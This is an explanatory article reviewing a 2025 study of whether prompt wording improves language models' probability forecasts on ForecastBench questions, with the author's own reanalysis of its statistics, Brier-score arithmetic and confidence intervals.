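# Can prompting make language models better forecasters? The 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues

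## What the study asked and how it measured accuracy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for a future event if asked. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, including the question and any instructions on how to answer it. Changing the wording of a prompt has made models much more accurate on some kinds of task. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked whether it does the same for forecasts of real events. They tested 55 alternative prompts in two experiments. In their main analysis, none reliably beat a one-sentence request for a probability, and three made the forecasts worse.

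Philipp Schoenegger (London School of Economics) and Cameron Jones (University of California, San Diego) wrote the paper with Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the Wharton School. Tetlock and Mellers are psychologists known for their work on forecasting tournaments and on "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative funded the work. The four preregistered their procedure and analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Preregistration keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the results they want. It matters more than usual here because another prompt is easy to try, and an experimenter who keeps trying will eventually find one that looks good. All figures for the study come from the preprint of June 2025. In October 2025 the computer-science bibliography dblp listed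 no other version, and a title search turned up no journal version.

### The Brier score

The study's measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N questions, with p for each forecast and o for each outcome,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with any useful knowledge should score below 0.25.

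As Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. If an event has a true chance of 70%, reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%. A prompt that only pushes a model towards more extreme probabilities will therefore make it less accurate, unless its forecasts were too close to 50% to begin with.

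*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put 200 questions to people and to models. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.096, the median forecast from the general public 0.121, and the best model 0.122. The public and the superforecasters differed by only 0.025, so a prompt could be useful even if it improved the score only a little.

### Reasons to expect better wording to help

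The best-known success of prompt wording is the sentence "Let's think step by step." In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added it before the model's answer and compared the results with those from the question alone. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The sentence makes the model write out intermediate steps, and the model can use the text of each step to produce the next.

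In the same experiments, the sentence brought no gain on commonsense questions, and accuracy on one of the two commonsense sets fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a later meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found that step-by-step prompting ("chain of thought", or CoT) helps mainly on maths and logic, and much less elsewhere. Forecasting involves some arithmetic but is mostly judgement about the world, so the precedent is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers.

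The benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning has also weakened with time, because developers now train models on worked solutions and the models write out steps without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found modest average gains for ordinary models and marginal ones for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on GSM8K. The step-by-step prompt still added 14 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, but only about two for Mathstral-7B, which is tuned for maths.

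Research on human forecasters gave a second reason to hope that prompting would help. Good forecasters tend to begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The set of similar events is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgment. For a question about whether a rocket will fly this month, the class might be all rockets with a launch date this month, only new designs, or only this company's launches, and each choice gives a different base rate.

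The forecaster then adjusts for what is particular to the case. The formal method is Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior probability and revises it by how strongly each piece of evidence favours one outcome over the other. Suppose 20 in 100 comparable launches flew on schedule, so the prior is 20%. Suppose also that the company has just received its launch licence, and that past records show 60% of launches that flew on schedule had a licence by this stage, compared with 20% of those that slipped. Then 12 of the 20 on-schedule launches and 16 of the 80 that slipped had a licence, so the chance for a launch with a licence is 12 out of 28, or about 43%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% prior is odds of 1 to 4, and a licence is three times as likely for launches that fly on schedule, so the odds become 3 to 4, which is again about 43%.

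Both habits are easy to turn into instructions. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) had already done so when they entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a three-month tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They cited research linking the use of base rates with human accuracy, and told the model to act as a superforecaster and take base rates into account. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20, which was not significantly different from answering 50% to every question, while the median of the human crowd scored 0.07. But they used only this one prompt, so nobody could tell from the result whether the instructions had helped, harmed or made no difference.

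*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025) describes earlier forecasting studies as typically relying on a limited set of prompts written by people. When researchers did compare wordings, the results were mixed. Karger and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, either a plain request for a probability or a "scratchpad" prompt that sets out steps for reasoning about the question before answering. With both prompts, the model also saw the crowd's current forecast or the latest value of the relevant data series. On the full set of 1,000 questions, it did better with the scratchpad, scoring 0.123 against 0.143 (lower is better). That large gap shrank to 0.009 on the 200 questions that people had also answered, and on those GPT-4 Turbo did better with the plain request.

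The scratchpad prompt came from Halawi and colleagues, who had picked it from a set of candidates for its accuracy. Their own test suggested that it helped only a little. When they removed the news search and specially trained model from their forecasting system, leaving the prompt as its only expected advantage, the system scored 0.206, compared with 0.208 for the best plain baseline. By 2025, the evidence that prompting could improve forecasts was therefore mixed, and no one had compared a large number of prompts on the same forecasting questions.

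### The questions and the control prompt

Both experiments used the same 100 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that Karger and colleagues built to keep models from scoring well by remembering answers. The benchmark releases a new set of questions about future events every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest by filling in templates with public data. One such question might be whether a share price or an interest rate will be higher on one date than on another. Schoenegger and colleagues sampled from the set dated 8 December 2024 and used yes-or-no questions that resolved that month.

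The date matters because it means no model could have read the answers during training. The latest knowledge cutoff in the study, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing, was July 2024, for Anthropic's two Claude models. OpenAI's models had a cutoff of October 2023.

Two of the questions show how mixed the set was. One, from the prediction market Polymarket, reads "Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024?" Another, generated from weather data, asks whether the daily average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport in central France will be higher on 15 December 2024 than on 8 December. For the first, a model can use reasoning based on SpaceX's record, its announced plans and its habit of missing them. The second depends almost entirely on the temperature on 8 December, which the model does not have. A fall is likely if that day was unusually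 warm, and a rise if it was cold. Without that temperature, a forecaster can do little better than answer near 50%, however good the prompt.

The study's prompts supplied no current information. Each prompt printed in the paper's appendices contains instructions and a slot for the question, with no news articles, background or crowd forecast. The authors note that they cut several prompts borrowed from earlier research so that the question was the only information supplied. A model whose training data ended in October 2023 therefore had to estimate the year's total number of Starship launches without the count so far, which a person forecasting on 8 December could have looked up.

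The evidence is mixed on whether access to news would have improved the forecasts. Halawi and colleagues found that removing the news search from one version of their system worsened its score from 0.186 to 0.206, while Karger and colleagues saw no improvement from adding recent articles. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how prompt wording affects the accuracy of models that could not look up news.

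Schoenegger and colleagues compared every other prompt with a plain control prompt. It reads "Please answer the following question with a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%", specifies the reply format "Forecast: X%", and then gives the question. It contains no instruction for or against reasoning. The other prompts add to this request or modify it, for instance by telling the model to explain its reasoning at each stage.

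### Comparing each prompt with the control

For each forecast, the authors subtracted the Brier score under the control prompt from the score under the alternative prompt for the same question and model. Suppose a model gave an event a 60% chance under the control and 70% under the alternative, and the event happened. The scores are 0.16 and 0.09, so the difference is −0.07. A negative difference means the alternative did better. Pairing the scores this way removes much of the noise that comes from differences in question difficulty and model ability.

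With four models and 100 questions, the first experiment gives up to 400 such differences for each prompt. The authors preregistered two ways of testing whether the average difference is zero. The simpler is a t-test, which compares the average with the spread of the individual differences and treats each difference as independent. They aren't fully independent, because the four models share much of their training material and may make similar errors on the same question, so 400 differences carry less information than 400 unrelated ones would. Every alternative prompt is also compared with the same control forecasts. If the control happened to do badly on a few questions, all the alternatives would look good on those questions.

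The primary analysis was a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates each prompt's effect while allowing for differences between questions and between language models. It gives each question and each language model its own adjustment up or down, called a random intercept. The authors describe this as the more conservative of the two analyses, and it deserves more weight where the results differ.

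Testing many prompts makes false successes more likely. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt had no effect, and researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Among 37 useless prompts, one or two would pass that test on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be about 85%.

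Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false discoveries when a study makes many comparisons. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value that falls under its threshold and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. With 37 tests, the threshold is 0.0014 for the smallest p-value, 0.0068 for the fifth and 0.0081 for the sixth.

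In the first experiment's t-tests, the fifth-smallest p-value was 0.005, which remained significant after the correction. The sixth was 0.015, which would have been significant on its own but was not after the correction, and neither were the larger ones. The correction cut the number of prompts that looked significantly better than the control from nine to three, while the two that looked significantly worse remained so.

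## The first experiment: 37 single instructions

For their first experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues wrote 37 alternatives to the control prompt, most of them built on one idea each. They gave all 38 prompts to four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. None of the four is a reasoning model, and all were more than two years old by December 2026.

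Each model answered each question once under each prompt, in a reply of up to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The authors set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0, so repeating a request should give nearly the same reply. The 15,200 requests produced 14,781 usable forecasts. The models refused the other 419, and 38% of these refusals came under one prompt, Abstention, which allowed the model to decline.

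Average Brier scores were 0.208 for Sonnet, 0.214 for Haiku, 0.215 for GPT-4o and 0.227 for Llama. All four beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, but not by much. The forecasts were also cautious, lying an average of 13.4 percentage points from 50% under the control prompt.

### The prompts

Schoenegger and colleagues took their ideas for the prompts from research on language models, human forecasting and judgement in general. Some prompts only make the model look at the question again, by repeating or rephrasing it. Others offer a motive. In one, the user pleads that the forecast matters to their career, and in another, the user promises a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing for a forecast of 50%. Some prompts warn against overconfidence, anchoring or round numbers. Several ask for a particular kind of reasoning, such as splitting the event into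 parts, staging a debate or imagining how the event came about, and one explains the Brier score.

Two of the prompts ask directly for a base rate. Base Rate First tells the model to start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the details of the case. Frequency-Based Reasoning asks, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" The authors credit that idea to a 1995 paper by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage on using counts to help people reason about probabilities.

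The Chain of Thought prompt tells the model to work step by step and explain its reasoning at each stage. The short superforecaster persona describes the model as "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions", but suggests no method.

Two other prompts are more elaborate. Bayesian Reasoning tells the model to start with a prior from historical data or general knowledge, then give an updated probability after each new piece of information, using the principle behind Bayes' rule. Propose-Evaluate-Select tells it to propose five candidate answers with reasons, evaluate their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the most promising one.

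### What the two analyses found

The table gives the results for these six prompts and for Step-Back, which asks the model to name a general principle that could guide its reasoning. The primary estimates come from the mixed-effects model, and the next two columns come from the t-tests. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Prompt | Primary estimate | Mean difference from control | t-test p-value, corrected | Average distance from 50% (points) |
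|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 | 0.022 | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 | 0.036 | 15.9 |
| Chain of Thought | −0.011 | −0.016 | 0.086 | 17.2 |
| Step-Back | −0.011 | −0.015 | 0.036 | 15.1 |
| Superforecaster persona (short) | −0.001 | −0.006 | 0.428 | 17.1 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 0.036 | 19.9 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 0.010 | 17.5 |

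In the primary analysis, only Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select had significant effects, and both made forecasts worse. In the t-tests, these two prompts were also significantly worse than the control, but Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back were significantly better. Appeals to the model's motives had no measurable effect on accuracy. Offering a tip moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 16 points, but barely changed their accuracy.

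According to the abstract, "references to base rates yield slight benefits", which is hard to reconcile with a primary analysis that showed no benefits. The benefits come from the t-tests, which the authors had also preregistered, but someone who read only the abstract would not know that the gains had failed the stricter test.

Even the t-tests provide only weak evidence that base rates in particular help. Step-Back, which does not mention them, did almost as well. Chain of Thought had the same average gain as Base Rate First and missed significance only because its effect varied more between forecasts. A third base-rate prompt, which asks for several reference classes and a weighted combination of their base rates, had a gain of 0.009 that was not significant.

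The two base-rate prompts also produced the lowest average forecasts of all 38, at about 43%, compared with 45% for the control. If most of the events did not happen, slightly lower forecasts would improve the score whether or not the model had chosen a sensible reference class.

### Two problems with the primary results

The mixed-effects model would normally take precedence over the t-tests where the two disagree, but its printed results have two problems. The calculations below are not in the paper but use only its published figures.

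The smaller problem is that the p-values printed as uncorrected have already been through the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests divided by its rank. The Frequency-Based Reasoning prompt has a z-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −2.563, which gives a raw p-value of 0.0104 under a normal distribution. That is the third-smallest of the 37, so the corrected value is 0.0104 × 37/3 = 0.128. The paper lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value. The values in its "Adj. p" column, such as 0.774 for this prompt, have been corrected twice.

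A note under the results incorrectly states that only the two harmful prompts were significant before adjustment. Four helpful prompts also had raw p-values below 0.05: Frequency-Based Reasoning (0.010), Base Rate First (0.039), Chain of Thought (0.041) and Step-Back (0.048). So did a third harmful prompt, the warning against round numbers (0.036). None of these five remains significant under any of the corrections, so the mistake does not change which prompts count as significant.

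The other, more serious problem is that the paper describes each estimate as a difference from the control, but the numbers look like differences from the average of the 37 alternative prompts. Differences from an average must add up to zero, and the 37 printed estimates add up to −0.002, which is zero within rounding error. Differences from the control need not add up to zero, and in the t-tests they add up to about −0.17, or −0.005 per prompt. The table shows that each primary estimate is also about 0.005 higher than the corresponding t-test difference, which is what subtracting the average would produce.

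A software default would explain both problems. This is a guess, because the paper names no software, but it does use "estimated marginal means", which the R package emmeans is named after. According to RDocumentation's *Contrasts and linear functions of EMMs*, the package's contrast function uses a method called "eff" by default. The package's list of methods on RDocumentation says that "eff" compares each group with the average of all groups and automatically applies a false-discovery correction. Someone who ran the function with its defaults and then corrected the p-values would produce both problems.

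If this is right, the primary analysis found two prompts clearly worse than the average alternative prompt and none clearly better. It did not test whether any prompt beat the control. That intended test would use the larger gains in the table's second column of numbers, but it would also have a wider margin of error, because it would have to allow for the control doing unusually well or badly on particular questions. The paper does not report enough to show whether the larger gains or the wider margin would matter more.

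That leaves the t-tests as the only published comparisons with the control, and their results look more certain than they are because the tests treat all the forecasts as independent. The evidence that Bayesian Reasoning hurts (t = 2.85) is about as strong as the evidence that Base Rate First helps (t = −2.97). The strongest evidence in either direction is that Propose-Evaluate-Select hurts (t = 3.69). The finding that some prompts hurt and none helped is therefore less secure than the paper suggests, although any gains were small and could have come from a single odd run of control forecasts.

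### Why Bayesian Reasoning may have hurt

The Base Rate First and Bayesian Reasoning prompts both start with how often similar events happen. The model then adjusts that rate loosely under Base Rate First, but makes a series of explicit updates under Bayesian Reasoning. If the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, the updates are the likely cause.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced a "superficial mimicry of Bayesian updating" without the underlying ability to reason with probabilities. They do not test this. One test would be to check whether each new probability in the replies follows from the prior and the stated strength of the evidence.

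Later research gives the idea some support. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and the probabilities needed to interpret each result, so each problem had an exact right answer. After a few experiments, models without reasoning gave answers far from the right one, while newer models with reasoning switched on came close on the simpler problems. These results are only loosely comparable with those for GPT-4o and the other forecasting models, which could write out their working, because the models without reasoning in this study had to give their probabilities immediately.

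Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule does not seem to correct the errors either. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models still departed from Bayesian updating when the prompt asked for it. But "mimicry" may be too strong a word for the larger models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that updates become more consistent with the theorem as models become larger and more capable.

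Correct arithmetic would not be enough, because a forecaster also needs to know how likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and how likely if it were not. In the protein problems, the model could work out those probabilities from the prompt. For a real event it has to guess them, and in a formal update any errors in its guesses carry through to the forecast. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tried explicit updating with probabilities estimated by the model, in a forecasting system that searches the web. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its forecast informally as it read. Murphy used much newer models than the 2025 study did, so the difficulty is not limited to GPT-4o.

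A model can also err by counting the same evidence several times. One of the study's questions was whether X, formerly Twitter, would declare bankruptcy in 2024. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with a prior of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and lists three pieces of evidence: advertisers have left, revenue has fallen, and lenders value the company's debt below face value. Suppose also that each of these, taken alone, is four times as common among companies about to go bankrupt as among the rest.

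If all three are signs of the same loss of advertising, together they should count as roughly one update, which makes the odds 4 to 49, or about 8%. A model that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by four three times and gets 64 to 49, or 57%. If there is no bankruptcy, the first forecast scores 0.006 and the second 0.32. Eight mistakes of that size in 100 forecasts would account for all of the prompt's 0.025 loss.

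The wording of the prompt encourages this sort of mistake. It calls for a new probability after "each new piece of information", but the models had no news and could only recall facts from their training data, some of which may have already shaped the prior.

Some current models do count evidence twice in controlled tests. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models sets of reports and told them which ones shared a source and how closely the reports depended on one another. When three reports were copies and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 with its reasoning turned off counted them as 2.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before answering, were almost exactly right. GPT-6 Luna, with no reasoning, tended to give the evidence too little weight and stayed too close to the prior. Double counting is therefore a plausible explanation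 for the 2025 result, but it can't be assumed for every model.

### Boldness and direction

Forecasts under the Bayesian prompt were 19.9 points from 50% on average, further than under any other prompt. Forecasts further from 50% are penalized more when they are wrong, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the loss in accuracy, because Chain of Thought also moved forecasts well away from 50%, to 17.2 points on average, without harming accuracy.

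The Brier score can be split into a penalty for boldness and a term that depends on whether the forecast leans the right way. A forecast at a distance x from 50%, with x written as a fraction, scores 0.25 + x² − x if it leans towards what happens and 0.25 + x² + x if it leans away. The x² term worsens the score in both cases, and is offset only when the forecast leans in the right direction.

The published averages and standard deviations imply an average x² of about 0.036 for the control, 0.053 for Chain of Thought and 0.063 for Bayesian Reasoning. (This calculation is not in the paper either.) Chain of Thought's penalty for boldness was therefore about 0.017 larger than the control's, yet its score was 0.016 better, so most of the extra boldness must have been in the right direction. Bayesian Reasoning's penalty was about 0.027 larger than the control's and its score was 0.025 worse, so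 its extra boldness offset almost none of the larger penalty.

Exaggerating the control's forecasts would have recovered more than that, because they were on the right side of 50% more often than not. So the Bayesian prompt must also have pushed some forecasts in the wrong direction. Double counting can do that, as in the bankruptcy example, where it turns a confident no into a weak yes. Badly guessed probabilities can do it too, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

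### Why Propose-Evaluate-Select may have hurt

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that models that don't really deliberate struggle to propose and judge competing predictions in a single reply, as Propose-Evaluate-Select requires. They point out that Self-Consistency, which asks for three answers and then the most consistent response, also produced worse forecasts, though the difference of 0.005 was not significant.

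A simpler possibility is that choosing one candidate discards information from the others. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. For example, if the candidates are 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the event does not happen, their scores average 0.258, while their mean, 46%, scores better, at 0.212. A model that picks the "most promising" candidate loses this advantage unless it is good at telling which candidate is best. Murphy found that averaging forecasts from separate runs of the same system did improve accuracy.

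Propose-Evaluate-Select's forecasts scored 0.028 worse than the control's. By the same calculation as before, boldness accounts for about 0.015 of that difference, or roughly half. The rest arose because its forecasts favored the wrong outcome more often, or more strongly, than the control's did.

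## The second experiment, and what the two can rule out

The first experiment mostly tested one instruction at a time, but the prompts people use in practice usually contain several. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 18 longer prompts, using the same 100 questions and the same control prompt. They tested the four models from the first experiment and added two reasoning models from OpenAI, o1 and the smaller o1-mini.

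### The 18 prompts

Ten of the prompts combine instructions from the nine first-experiment prompts that had beaten the control in t-tests before correction for multiple comparisons. Seven of the ten are pairs, such as Base Rate First with Chain of Thought. The other three are larger. All LLM combines instructions from research on language models, All Human uses those from research on human judgement, and All contains both sets. The instructions in All Human are to find a base rate and adjust it, list pros and cons, describe how the event came about and how it failed to, imagine further scenarios, and say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

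Three more prompts came from tools that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for writing prompts. OpenAI's tool produced a short one with three steps and a sample answer. Anthropic's two tools produced the others, one by writing a new prompt and one by improving an existing prompt. The improved prompt is the most elaborate of the three, with nine steps that include rating each factor's impact from 1 to 10.

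The last five prompts came from published research on forecasting with language models. Two are from Halawi and colleagues. A shortened version of their scratchpad asks the model to give reasons for no, give reasons for yes, and weigh them. Their Mandatory Probability prompt tells the model to give a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", to use the base rate if it can't answer, and to write nothing else. A third prompt, Yes vs. No Reflection, has seven steps, including a check of the first estimate for over- or underconfidence.

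The fourth prompt is a long superforecaster persona from an earlier paper by Schoenegger, Tetlock and others. The short persona in the first experiment gave no method, but this one explains what makes a good Brier score, tells the model to start from base rates, warns against adjusting too much, and lists Tetlock's "10 commandments of superforecasting". Superforecasters wrote the fifth prompt, Conditional Odds, for ForecastBench.

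### Results

| Prompt | Origin | Primary estimate | Mean difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Human | Combination | −0.009 | −0.017 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning + Chain of Thought | Combination | −0.008 | −0.016 |
| Chain of Thought + Deep Breath | Combination | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| All | Combination | −0.006 | −0.014 |
| Base Rate First + Frequency-Based Reasoning | Combination | −0.004 | −0.012 |
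| Anthropic prompt generator | Tool | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| OpenAI prompt generator | Tool | −0.003 | −0.011 |
| Superforecaster persona (long) | Research | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| All LLM | Combination | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| Step-Back + Hypothetical Scenario Analysis | Combination | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| Echo + Chain of Thought | Combination | 0.000 | −0.008 |
| Base Rate First + Chain of Thought | Combination | 0.000 | −0.007 |
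| Scratchpad | Research | +0.003 | −0.004 |
| Hypothetical Scenario Analysis + Premortem | Combination | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Yes vs. No Reflection | Research | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Mandatory Probability | Research | +0.006 | −0.002 |
| Anthropic prompt improver | Tool | +0.006 | −0.001 |
| Conditional Odds | Research | +0.023 | +0.016 |

In the primary analysis, only Conditional Odds had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse. All Human did best, but its estimated effect of −0.009 was not significant.

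As in the first experiment, the primary estimates seem to compare each prompt with the average alternative rather than with the control. They add up to about zero, and each is 0.007 to 0.009 higher than that prompt's difference from the control.

In the table's last column, 17 of the 18 prompts beat the control. Six of these gains had p-values below 0.05 before correction, but none remained significant afterwards. All 17 gains depend on the same control forecasts, so they are not 17 separate pieces of evidence.

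Base Rate First and Chain of Thought had each beaten the control by 0.016 in the first experiment, but combined they beat it by only 0.007. The two instructions may prompt much the same reasoning, or the original gains may have been partly luck.

The authors report that effects for the reasoning models were "largely identical" but print no separate results for those models. A pooled average could hide a difference. If a prompt improved the two reasoning models by 0.02 and did nothing for three others, the average gain would be 0.008, which is too small to stand out here.

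The t-tests also use only 447 to 467 comparisons for each prompt, although six models and 100 questions allow 600. Refusals are unlikely to explain the gap, since even o1-mini returned 1,674 of its 1,900 forecasts. The analysis may have left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the paper gives an average Brier score for each of the other five models but not for Haiku. Five models would allow at most 500 comparisons for each prompt.

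### The prompt that made forecasts worse

Conditional Odds has five steps:

1. Rephrase the question as a statement about the future.
2. Give the odds that the statement will turn out to be true, as if taking a bet.
3. Think of two or three related statements that, if true, would make the original more or less likely.
4. Give new odds for the original statement, assuming that each related statement is true.
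5. Consider all of these odds and settle on a final forecast.

The weakness may lie in step 4. The model never has to estimate how likely the related statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false, and it needs both to combine the numbers correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is asked whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and gives odds equivalent to 2% in step 2. It then estimates a 40% chance if X misses a debt payment. The original 2% should already allow for a possible missed payment, so the second figure is no reason to change the forecast. A model that averages the two gets 21%. If X does not declare bankruptcy, averaging raises the model's Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.044.

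The published averages fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Forecasts made with the Conditional Odds prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between 41.5% and 44.8%. If 35% of the events happened, raising every forecast by seven percentage points, from an average of 43% to 50%, would worsen the score by 0.016, which is the full difference between the prompt and the control. The two harmful prompts in the first experiment also raised the average forecast, by about two percentage points.

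The original version of the prompt did no such harm when Karger and colleagues used it. They supplied news articles, background and the rules for resolving each question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.140 with this prompt and 0.139 with the scratchpad prompt. Without that material, a model has to invent related statements about a situation it knows only from old training data.

Conditional Odds was clearly worse than the average of the 18 prompts, but the evidence that it was worse than the control, a plain request, is weaker. In the t-test against the control, its loss of 0.016 had a p-value of 0.036 before correction and 0.124 after, so it may not have been worse.

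### How large a gain could the study have missed?

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering has a "minimal to nonexistent effect" on forecasting. A lack of significant gains does not show this, because a study that is too small can miss a real gain. The confidence intervals show which gains remain possible. The paper does not report them, but its figures are enough to calculate them.

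Dividing an estimate by its z-ratio gives the standard error. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the best prompt in the first experiment, this is 0.014 / 2.563, or about 0.0055, and the other prompts in both experiments have similar standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.011, on each side of the estimate. The interval therefore runs from −0.025 to −0.003 for Frequency-Based Reasoning, from −0.020 to +0.002 for All Human, and from −0.013 to +0.009 for the long persona.

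The first interval excludes zero even though the result was not significant after correction, because the interval does not account for the other 36 prompts. If all 37 had been equally good, the best would still have looked about 0.012 better than the average by luck. With 18 equally good prompts, it would have looked about 0.010 better, so All Human's 0.009 is what one would expect from chance.

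These intervals probably describe differences from the average prompt. For the comparison with the control, the t-test figures for Frequency-Based Reasoning give an interval of −0.031 to −0.007. This is too narrow because it is calculated as if the models' forecasts on the same question were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends larger "clustered" standard errors for related groups of questions, and the same reasoning applies to several models answering one question. In the worst case, where all four models gain or lose by the same amount on each question, the standard error would double and the interval would run from −0.042 to +0.004.

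Gains of this size would matter. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench. At that rate, a gain of 0.003 would equal about two months of progress, and a gain of 0.025 about a year and a half.

The two scales differ. ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, gives equal weight to market questions and data-series questions, and supplies the current value of each data series. It also gives some models the current market forecast, which several copied. On market questions without that forecast, a setup closer to the 2025 study's, models were improving by 0.036 a year.

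The study would probably have missed a gain of 0.016, which equals a year's progress. With 37 prompts tested, a single prompt's estimated advantage had to be at least about 0.018 to count as significant. A prompt with a true advantage of 0.016 would reach that less than half the time, unless other prompts also did well, which would lower the threshold.

The two experiments rule out much larger gains for these models and questions. Even with the worst-case standard errors, the interval for each of the 55 prompts excludes a gain of 0.05. The experiments also show little sign that the choice among sensible long prompts matters. Without Conditional Odds, the primary estimates in the second experiment have a standard deviation of 0.0047, slightly less than the 0.0055 expected from noise. In the first experiment, the standard deviation without the two harmful prompts is 0.0067, so a few small differences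 between prompts are possible.

To show that a prompt has no meaningful effect, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction. If they chose 0.005, they would need nearly five times as many questions. That is feasible, since Bastani and colleagues describe rounds of 500 questions.

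### Reasons to take the result seriously

Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered both analyses, used models from three companies and included prompts that other researchers had designed to improve forecasts. A large benefit from any of the prompts would probably have shown up in the results.

The second experiment was also biased towards finding a gain. Schoenegger and colleagues chose instructions that had worked on these 100 questions, then tested combinations of them on the same questions. An instruction that had done well by luck had a fair chance of doing well again, especially because most of the models and the control prompt were the same. Even so, no combination beat the control significantly after correction.

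The other prompts are a fairer test, because nobody had chosen them for their results on these questions. The ten combinations beat the control by an average of 0.011. The seven prompts from tools and published research, leaving out Conditional Odds, beat it by 0.006. Some of the combinations' advantage may therefore come from how the authors chose them.

### Limits of the design

The models' lack of current information made some easy questions hard. One was whether the 90-day average of a US overnight interest rate would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December 2024. The Federal Reserve had cut rates in September and November, so the average was almost certain to fall, but none of the models could have had information about the cuts.

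Other short-term questions, such as those about share prices, are close to coin flips even with current data, and including them shrinks a prompt's average effect. If half the questions were unpredictable, a prompt that improved the rest by 0.03 would produce an average gain of only 0.015.

The outcomes may also be related to one another. Karger and colleagues warn that their tests treat questions as independent and could overstate certainty if the questions are related. The risk is greater here because there were only 100 questions, all resolved in the same month. If share prices generally fell during that period, a prompt that lowered every forecast would seem to improve forecasting on all the share-price questions at once.

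Every comparison relied on a single set of control forecasts, which could matter because even trivial changes to the control prompt can move the score. In the first experiment's t-tests, printing the question twice improved the score by 0.009, as did telling the model to take a deep breath. Adding that the forecast mattered to the user's career changed nothing. A gain of 0.016 from a base-rate prompt is therefore hard to interpret. Several reworded versions of the control would have given a steadier baseline.

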